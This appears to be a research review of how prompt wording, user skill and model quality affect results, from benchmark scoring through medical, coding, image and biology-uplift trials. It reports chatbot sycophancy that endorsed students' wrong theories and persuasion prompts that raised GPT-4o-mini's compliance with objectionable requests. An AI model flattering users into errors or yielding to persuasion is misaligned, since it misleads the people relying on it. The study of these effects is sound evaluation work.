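Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the spread between prompts comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and scored the answers in two ways where possible. The traditional way was to compare the probabilities the model gave to the options, or to search its reply for text in a fixed form. The new way was to have a second model judge whether the reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

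On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of a small open model called Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts with traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Guessing would achieve about 25% with four options. When the second model did the scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings on different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

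Better rules can work as well as a second model. On MATH, a maths test, the traditional program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and its scores were already stable.

These results cast doubt on the largest effects in the earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the options, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks, which made up 29 of their 39 tasks. But Hua and colleagues didn't repeat those experiments, so we don't know how much of the 76-point difference was real. Formatting also matters to a company whose software processes the replies, because the software may reject a correct answer in the wrong form. The second model's judgments are closer to what someone reading a reply in a chat window would experience.

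The prompt's wording still affected results when the scoring was careful. Human markers checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 prompts. On ARC-Challenge, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, this was true of only 52%. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, changing the prompt could change whether Gemma-2 answered correctly. These differences largely cancel out in an average over many questions, but they matter to someone who asks a question only once.

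### Tips, threats and expert personas

Advice about prompting often consists of phrases to add to a request. The Generative AI Labs at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, have tested several of these phrases since 2025. According to Wharton's *Research and Insights* page, asking for step-by-step reasoning gave modest average gains in models that don't reason by default, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little from it and took 20–80% longer.

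Threatening a model or offering it a tip made no significant difference on difficult benchmarks. Telling it it was "a world-class physics expert" didn't reliably make it more accurate either. An expert persona from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and telling a model to act as a layperson or a toddler often did. Wharton recommends giving a model specific instructions about the task instead of a persona.

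As in the GPQA results, changing the prompt made the answers to some questions much better or worse, which the averages did not show. The researchers found no reliable way to predict which answers would change. A user who threatens the model, gets a better answer and concludes that threats work may just have been lucky.

*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts led to longer replies, which cost more because providers charge by length. It estimated that if every prompt were impolite instead of polite, the longer replies would add $369,000 a day in revenue.

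Wording can affect whether a model agrees to help more than it affects the accuracy of its answers. In another Wharton study, GPT-4o-mini complied with 72.0% of objectionable requests when the prompt used persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority, and with 33.3% when it didn't.

### Researchers' prompts and users' prompts

Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompter could get, and the 5th as the score of a user who is new to prompting. But their prompts didn't come from experts or beginners, so the gap between these scores may not measure the value of prompting skill. On MMLU, they generated the variations by changing the format, and every prompt contained the complete question.

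The 5th percentile therefore probably overestimates how well beginners do. Mizrahi and colleagues removed paraphrases that described the task incorrectly, which made up 10% of the paraphrases for one set of tasks and about 16% for another. That makes sense in a study of wording, but real users also describe their problems incorrectly or, like those in the study by Chang and colleagues, leave things out. For example, someone asking about a dispute with a landlord may forget to say which country they live in, a detail that every paraphrase of a complete question would include.

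The 95th percentile may underestimate experts for a similar reason. An expert can attach the lease, question a doubtful answer or ask for something else, all of which change more than the wording. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, some models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions scored below 25% when they had to complete a text without options, or below 10% when they had to find errors in one. Part of the difference is due to guessing, which is easier from a list. But a user who asks a model to choose between four painters may still get a correct answer where another user, who asks it to check a paragraph about the painting, gets a wrong one. People who ask a model for different things can therefore get very different results, even if rewording a question changes its score by only a point or two.

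## How people differ when they prompt the same model

Researchers have randomly assigned people to do a harmless task with different models or with no model, to see what happens when people write their own prompts.

### Where a correct diagnosis gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios, which described symptoms, medical history and daily habits as if they were the participant's own. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

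Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and could chat with it for as long as they liked without knowing which it was. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the models the full text of each scenario and the same questions, to see how they scored without a human user.

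On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, so if a third of the participants with models succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

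Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the correct answers went missing.

| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

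When the models had the full scenario, they mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and participants included one in their final answers at most about 35% of the time. More than half of the total drop therefore occurred after the model had replied.

The researchers read 30 transcripts to find out why the models did worse in conversation. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could reply. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down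 in a dark room.

The second loss occurred because participants could hardly tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% would have been correct.

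The measured gap between the models alone and the people using them may be slightly too large. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to be counted as correct. The model-alone score also depends on a tidier description than a person with a real illness could give. Bean and colleagues randomized which model people used but not how skilled they were, so their main comparison doesn't show how much better an experienced user would have done.

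Measuring this kind of loss without human participants would be much cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried replacing them with GPT-4o, told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than the real people, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They were also far too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. How well they named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. Exam scores were also a poor guide to real people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the scenario right.

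### Users who bring a wrong theory

People can also mislead a model by telling it what they believe. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and this tendency, called sycophancy, is most harmful when the user is wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning but weren't fluent in it, so they were novices in the subject, though not necessarily in using chatbots.

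Each student tried to repair two programs that train a model to sort data into categories. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. One mistake was that the data contained ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. For one program, the students used a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken theories, and for the other, a chatbot that corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and were meant to behave alike when the student's theory was right.

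Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the other chatbot, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. Because every student used both chatbots, differences in ability between students can't explain the result.

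Someone who asks "why does this program do badly on new data?" gives the model less to agree with than someone who writes "I think the program needs more data, so how do I add some?" An expert would be less likely to start from the wrong theory and more likely to notice that the suggested fix doesn't work. The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain, because Bo and colleagues made one chatbot agreeable and encouraged students to state their beliefs. They also didn't test any experts.

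### How much of a better model's gain comes from its users

Participants in the medical trial never found out whether they were right. *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) used a task where people could see how well they were doing. Each of 1,893 online participants was shown one of 15 pictures and asked to recreate it by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator, and they could see their earlier attempts beside the target. Everyone received $4, and the most successful fifth received another $8.

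The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, to its more advanced successor DALL-E 3, or to a version of DALL-E 3 in which a language model rewrote every prompt first. Participants didn't know which version they had or that anything was rewriting their prompts. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images with it and measured how similar each image was to the target. They did this with CLIP, a program that turns images into lists of numbers.

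People using DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was about the same, so the extra words were not padding. The differences in prompt length and results both grew as people made more attempts.

This raises the question of how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the longer prompts. To find out, Jahani and colleagues ran everyone's prompts again on both models. Let S(p, m) be the average similarity when prompts written by users of model p run on model m, with 2 and 3 standing for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Then:

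total gain = S(3, 3) − S(2, 2)

model part = S(2, 3) − S(2, 2)

prompting part = S(3, 3) − S(2, 3)

The model part, 0.0084 or 51% of the total, is what people would have gained if they had kept writing prompts as they did for DALL-E 2. The prompting part, 0.0079 or 48%, is the further gain from the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The prompting part is less certain than the model part, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time.

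This is the basis for the claim that half of the improvement came from users, but the split depends on which change we count first. If we start with the prompts, we compare them on the old model, DALL-E 2. There, the DALL-E 3 users' prompts did only 0.0020 better than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this order, the prompts account for about 12% of the gain and the model for the other 88%.

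When dividing the gain between the model and the users, it is valid to count either the new model or the new prompts first. About a third of the total gain appeared only when the two were combined, and the paper's method credits that third to the users. But the users' changes also depended on the model. For example, asking for a red scarf on the left-hand chair is useful only if the model can put it there. The results therefore show that people had to change their prompts to get the full benefit of DALL-E 3. They don't show that better prompting generally helps as much as a better model.

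Automatic prompt rewriting made people's results with DALL-E 3 worse. They still did better than people with DALL-E 2, but by only 0.0069, 58% less than the gain without rewriting. They would probably have done at least as well with plain DALL-E 3 and the shorter prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 2. The 58% refers to the gain over DALL-E 2, although MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the experiment, says that rewriting degraded performance by 58%. According to the article, the language model often added details or changed the meaning of a prompt. That is a serious problem for someone copying a picture, but it might help someone who only has a vague idea of what they want.

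### Skill with models and knowledge of the subject

These trials show that people often get less from a model than it could give them, but they don't show whether people lack knowledge of the subject or skill with models. Riedl and Weidmann tried to separate these two explanations. On average, people in their study scored 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points higher with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

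Their method uses a formula like PromptEval's, but it estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with a model, rather than one number for each prompt. The formula also accounts for how hard each question is, so people who happen to get harder questions are not at a disadvantage.

In the invented tax-law example, the clerk and the programmer each scored 20 alone. With model A, the clerk scored 35 and the programmer 90. Their uplifts were 15 and 70 points, so the average uplift of 42.5 points is far from what either of them gained.

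*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that a statistical model with two abilities per person, one for solving problems alone and one for working with an AI model, predicted answers better than one with a single general ability. The margin was about five times its standard error, which rules out the explanation that clever people simply do better at everything. The two abilities can still be related, so people who are good at solving problems alone may also tend to do better than average with an AI model.

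Riedl and Weidmann linked perspective-taking ability to success with AI. According to the 2026 paper, someone with none of this ability would be expected to gain nothing from the model. That estimate has a very wide margin of error, and the link is a correlation, so some other trait might explain it.

Knowing the subject still matters. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested consultants at the Boston Consulting Group on data science problems outside their normal work. They designed the problems so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them without human input at several steps. They randomly assigned some consultants to use GPT-4 after a short training session, while the others learned to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. Each consultant received two of three 90-minute tasks.

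The consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction, on a scale where zero was the average score of professional data scientists working without AI. Those who could already code a little did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics. This fits the idea that some knowledge of a subject helps people use a model's answers, although people who can code may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The paper reports 573 participants in its summary and 986 in its description of the trial, but only 487 submitted work. The results could be biased if the people who gave up differed between the two groups.

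In another trial, skill with models seemed to matter more than general education. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They gave ChatGPT Pro accounts to a randomly chosen group, while the other apprentices worked without internet access, as they would in their exams. One task was part of the apprentices' training, and two were deliberately beyond it.

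Apprentices with ChatGPT scored 44 percentage points higher on the familiar task and 26 to 31 points higher on the others. Part of the gain came from apprentices attempting problems they would otherwise have left blank. The gains would probably have been smaller if the control group had been able to search the internet.

The gains were generally larger among apprentices whose self-reported AI literacy was above the median, but didn't vary systematically with their education before the apprenticeship. The difference was mostly linked to whether people said they could use AI effectively, not whether they said they understood how it works. This is some of the most direct evidence that people with more elicitation skill get more uplift. But people can misjudge their own skill, and the researchers didn't assign literacy at random, so apprentices who said they were good with AI may also have been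 more motivated to use it.

Even a person who knows a subject well can lose time by using AI. In a 2025 trial, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks. The programmer Simon Willison suspects that people need far more practice with these tools than they expect, and points out that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor, the main tool in the study. His explanation is plausible, but a trial with 16 people can't do much to separate it from others. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, so they would have had little reason to change how they used it.

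Broader research on combining people with AI also suggests that the user's ability matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled the results of many earlier experiments. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone, by a medium-sized margin. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task know when to ignore the AI. The type of participant made no significant difference in itself, so the result depended on how good people were compared with the AI they were using.

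### Whether short training closes the gap

If elicitation skill were easy to teach, the differences between users might not last long, because a short course or a video could reduce them. To test this, researchers would have to give two groups the same model, train only one group, and compare the results on new tasks. They would also need a group of experienced users to show how large the gap was before training. If untrained people scored 50, trained people 58 and experienced users 80, the training would have raised scores by 8 points but closed only about a quarter of the gap.

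The trial by Wiles and colleagues didn't separate these effects. The consultants with GPT-4 received 20 minutes of videos and practice, but no group had GPT-4 without the training, so we can't tell how much of the 49-point gain in coding depended on it. Twenty minutes is short even for a trial. A laboratory study of biology novices, described in the next section, gave them four hours.

The same trial gives a reason to doubt that a brief introduction improves judgment. Afterwards, the consultants who had used GPT-4 were worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, and overestimated it more. They were also no better at technical questions without its help. They had learned to produce good work with the model without learning when to distrust it, which would be particularly dangerous in a task like the medical one, where the user has to choose between right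 and wrong suggestions.

Brosch and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Mehmood and colleagues (2026), who found that targeted training in an AI tool increased both how much people used it and how much more productive it made them. People who use a tool more may get more done even if they are no better at prompting it, so the result supports training but doesn't necessarily show that it improves prompting skill.

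People also learn to prompt without being taught. In an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, participants using DALL-E 3 wrote increasingly detailed prompts over their ten attempts. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers.

People probably learn to prompt faster when they can see what the model got wrong. A participant copying a picture of a dog can see that the generated dog is facing the wrong way and correct that in the next prompt. Someone who asks about a headache may never find out that the model missed the cause, so they could learn very little from a hundred such conversations. The students in the trial by Bo and colleagues could run their programs and see the scores, but most still didn't notice that one chatbot was agreeing with their mistakes. Berger, Burton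 and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn to work with AI.

### Better models and the differences between users

A better model might narrow the gap between novices and experts by guessing what a poor prompt leaves out, or by asking the user about it. But it might also follow detailed instructions that an older model would have ignored, which would mostly help people who can write them.

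Jahani told MIT Sloan that the people who started out performing worst in his experiment gained the most, which narrowed the differences in results. He added that this might not hold for open-ended work. When the goal is to copy a picture, nobody can do better than a perfect copy, so people who are already close have little left to gain. If a better model raises a beginner's score from 40 to 75 and an expert's from 80 to 95 on a 100-point test, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, but the test can't measure whether the expert could now do something much harder.

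Brosch and colleagues note that weaker performers also gained more in several earlier studies, including some of office writing and customer service. But those studies compared people with AI to people without it, and mostly ranked them by how well they did their jobs. They show that AI can help less skilled workers catch up, but not whether less skilled prompters catch up when the model improves. A clerk who is bad at writing reports but good at using models may gain more than anyone, while an equally bad writer who seldom uses models gains almost nothing. The average gap between good and bad writers would shrink, but a new gap would open between the two clerks. The apprentices' results are consistent with this, since gains tended to be larger on tasks that people did badly without AI and among people who said they used AI well.

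Jahani's own data also contain evidence of a widening gap. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 were barely better than those written for DALL-E 2 when both sets ran on DALL-E 2, but the difference was about four times as large on DALL-E 3, so wording mattered more on the more capable model. This compares the averages of two randomly assigned groups, not skilled and unskilled people, so it doesn't contradict his remark that the weakest performers gained most. People who did badly at first may have been among those who improved their prompts.

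Comparisons of different models used by different people give weak support to the same conclusion. In the medical trial, GPT-4o on its own chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. But participants using either model were no better at this than people without one, so GPT-4o's advantage gave them no measurable benefit.

People doing technical research seem to have benefited much more from a better model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

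Giving everyone the same task avoids a problem in studies of real work, where people may choose different tasks when they have a better model. Random assignment should also spread skill fairly evenly between the groups, although in a small trial one group can still end up with more of the best people. The speed-up compares the models across all participants, so it doesn't show whether the better prompters gained more than the rest. METR published the pilot as a research note, with less review than its full studies.

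The medical trial and METR's pilot don't show that only experts benefit from better models, because the tasks have almost nothing in common and the models in the medical trial were about two years older. A researcher trying to speed up a program can measure every version and discard the slower ones, so they can soon see whether a better model's suggestions help. The medical participants had no way to test a suggestion, and an expert prompter with no medical training might have had the same problem.

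## Biology trials with novices

Governments and AI developers worry that a model could help someone with no biology training make a biological weapon. A model's own score on a biology test doesn't show whether it could, because the person would still have to get the knowledge out of the model, recognise it and carry out the work. Two trials published in February 2026 therefore compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. In one, the novices with models were right more than three times as often on a range of biology tasks. In the other, run in a real laboratory, models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work.

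### Fifty-seven people and eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, who had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Most of this group did a single long coding task, with or without models.

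All of these people were novices in biology, but some had tested language models or written prompts, professionally or in earlier studies. According to the paper, the participants included expert red teamers (people who probe models for weaknesses). The trial is therefore better evidence about people who don't know biology than about people who have never used a chatbot.

Participants with model access could switch between several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

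After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimate that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. The answers of novices with models tended to improve as they spent longer with them, while the answers of those without models hardly changed.

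Models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, where people with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every participant had received the most important scientific paper for that task, which probably left less for the models to add.

The paper's summary describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

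odds without models = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

odds with models = 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.219

accuracy with models = 0.219 / 1.219 = 0.18

Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies only because correct answers were rare. If the novices had been right half the time without models, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The margin of error on the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so for someone who starts at 5%, accuracy with models could be from about 12% to 27%.

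### Why the models did better on their own

Zhang and colleagues also gave many of the questions straight to the models. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 21.1 (best model), 10.7 (average model) |

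In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people had to describe their symptoms to the model, and many left something out. The biology novices, however, had each question in a document, so they could have pasted it into a model and copied the reply. Doing this with a strong model would have roughly doubled their score on the molecular biology test.

The researchers think the novices used weak strategies and relied on the models too little. They observed that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Of the participants with models, 83.1% tried to check the models' answers, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. (These percentages fit counts out of 77, not 57, so the paper may have counted some people once for each set of tasks.) Checking is usually a good habit, but a novice who can't tell which answer is right may replace a correct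 answer with a wrong one.

That last finding is a correlation, and deferring to a model helps only when the model is right more often than the user. The novices were also overconfident. When those using models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. They may have confidently overruled correct answers, or accepted wrong ones that sounded authoritative. Advice to trust the models more would help in the first case but do harm in the second. On the molecular biology test, a novice who trusted a strong model completely would still have been wrong about half the time.

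Part of the shortfall may come from which model people chose rather than how they prompted it. A researcher can pick out the best model after marking all the answers, but a novice has to choose one beforehand. Suppose five models would score 49%, 40%, 35%, 30% and 25% on a test. Someone who chose one at random and copied its answers perfectly would score 36% on average, 13 points below the best model. The most popular model in the trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of all messages.

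Comparisons across generations of models exaggerate the gap further. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) compares the novices' 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The novices had used older models, so the difference reflects both the elicitation gap and some months of progress in the models.

### Small groups and unequal tests

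Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the main exception to the models' lead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems like these. However, participants worked on only 18 of its questions, with one person per question. Their score of 27.8% would be five correct answers out of 18, and the best model's 21.1% would be about four. A few participants also found questions from the exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. A lead of roughly one question on a partly leaked test is very weak evidence that novices add something to a model.

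The other samples were small too. The same ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so a few careful or careless participants could have shifted the results. About 15 people attempted each coding task. On one of these tasks, people with models averaged 77.8% and people without them 16.7%, which would fit seven successes out of nine and one out of six. The advantage is probably real, but its size could easily have been very different with another 15 people.

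People and models also took the tests under different conditions. On most sets, the models answered once from a plain prompt, while people had an hour and a half or more. On the long virology task, participants were given the key paper, but the models had to find the literature themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, which lowered the average for models. The instructions for people left out a required part of the final step, so the researchers marked people on seven criteria and models on ten. These differences make the comparison between people and models on that task unreliable.

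Most participants in the written tasks were hourly staff who received no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it may also have given them little reason to try a fourth prompt after the third had failed, as someone with a real goal would.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The second trial tested whether novices could do laboratory work, not only answer questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought 153 people into a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half of them studied a biological subject, so many knew some biology.

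The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked on five harmless tasks that together imitated the steps of making a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose which items to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hold participants back than in an ordinary product.

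All 153 people received four hours of training in using models before they were randomly assigned to work with or without them, so both groups had the same starting point. The training covered how to write prompts, upload images and documents, and guard against invented answers. No group used models without training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

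Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models. One core task mostly required following a routine carefully over many days, and 68.8% of people with models succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of people without them. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about 6% of the time. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the five tasks, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models.

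After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a lower success rate, but it makes a fourfold improvement in hands-on work unlikely, at least with these models and users.

### What so few successes can show about skill

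Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, far more than did. A separate survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the true figures were so low because the chance of completing all the core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. The figures were also hard to interpret because, when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can greatly change the result.

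To see how this affects the main comparison, suppose that people without models have a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks. Their chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If models raised the chance for each task to 50%, the chance for all three would be 0.5³, or 12.5%, which is nearly double. But the researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. So the result of four against five is quite compatible with a worthwhile benefit from models.

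The researchers also looked for signs that skill with models mattered, but only in the procedural task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones. Among people with models, neither the amount of text exchanged with the models per session nor the number of images uploaded predicted success, and 40% never uploaded an image. The researchers also compared people with and without models, and found no clear sign that people with more experience of models gained more from having them.

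These results do not rule out an effect of elicitation skill. For heavier use, the estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with a margin of error from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy users might have done somewhat worse or a great deal better. The result for earlier experience is also inconclusive, since chance would produce a pattern that strong about 12% of the time.

The amount of text is also a poor measure of skill, because someone who asks one good question, gets a correct answer and goes back to the bench uses very little, while someone who is stuck may paste in the same confused description twenty times. If struggling people use models more, heavy use could correlate with failure even when each conversation helps a little. Four hours of training may also have reduced some of the differences that the researchers were trying to detect.

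The task also matters. Transcripts show that participants usually got step-by-step instructions for the procedural task. They had much more trouble with another core task, which began with a design problem that could be solved entirely on a computer. They had to work out which of the available components would fit together, and the models often gave wrong answers. Prompting skill would probably have helped most there, but too few people succeeded at the task for the researchers to test this.

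Hong and colleagues think poor elicitation may be part of the explanation. They suggest that using a model well may take more prompting skill than the participants already had or learned in the training. They also point out that experts usually write the test questions for models, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know the right terms, what to ask next or when an answer is incomplete. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, and those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

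### A second look at the failures

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a non-profit that develops biology tests for AI models, and RAND, an American think tank, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a new analysis of the same trial. The team read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out where people had gone wrong in the design task.

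By the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models had requested materials for the task, and 56 of these had requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded. That made it look as though most people had solved the problem on the computer and then failed in the lab for lack of hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several components and received full credit even though only some were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which components each person had used in their last attempt.

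| Progress in the design task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right components in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 people made a choice that could not have worked, however good their manual skills. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. By the original count, the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 56, or 21%.

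If the other 31 had also made a workable choice and then succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 13 more successes, roughly doubling the total. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may have been more careful in general and so better at lab work too. For this reason, Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at this stage could be as high as 41%.

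The recount doesn't show that the models made people's choices worse. Showing that would require the same recount for the group without models, whose members may have chosen just as badly after searching the internet. Hong and colleagues found that people with models made their first requests sooner, but that, by the generous count, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. Of the 22 steps they tracked, finishing this design task was the only one that more people completed without models than with them.

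SecureBio also has a stake in the debate. Some of its staff took part in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and others have argued publicly that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse. But the recount is based on participants' notebooks, which are better evidence of what they used than a list of what they asked for.

### How newer models cope with poor prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make. They also found that the older models were much less robust to low-quality prompts. They expect that a new trial with current models could show greater uplift.

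These findings suggest that better models can narrow the gap between novices and experts, at least on this kind of task. A safety team that tested old and new models only with expert prompts could therefore miss most of the change in what novices can do.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, in which longer, more detailed prompts made more of a difference on the better image generator, but the tasks are different. A picture can match its target in many details, and the user has to supply them. The design task had one correct solution for each product, and participants already had files with all the information needed to find it. A more capable model can recover from a vague question about those files because the answer doesn't depend on what the user wants.

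A model that handles poor prompts well still can't make up for information the user never provides, such as the one step a novice did differently in a failed attempt. Good results on the poor prompts of 2025 therefore don't guarantee that a novice will complete eight weeks of lab work, because each conversation depends on what happened at the bench that day.

### Poor prompting, wrong answers or clumsy hands

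The uplift in the laboratory trial may have been weak because the participants prompted the models badly, because the models gave wrong answers however people asked, or because the participants lacked the practical skill to use good advice.

Hands-on skill clearly mattered to some extent. On the second day, the researchers relaxed the passing requirement for an introductory test of manual accuracy because so few people were meeting it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people needed to see how an experienced person moves and what a healthy sample looks like. Of the 29 people who made a workable choice in the design task, 17 still failed.

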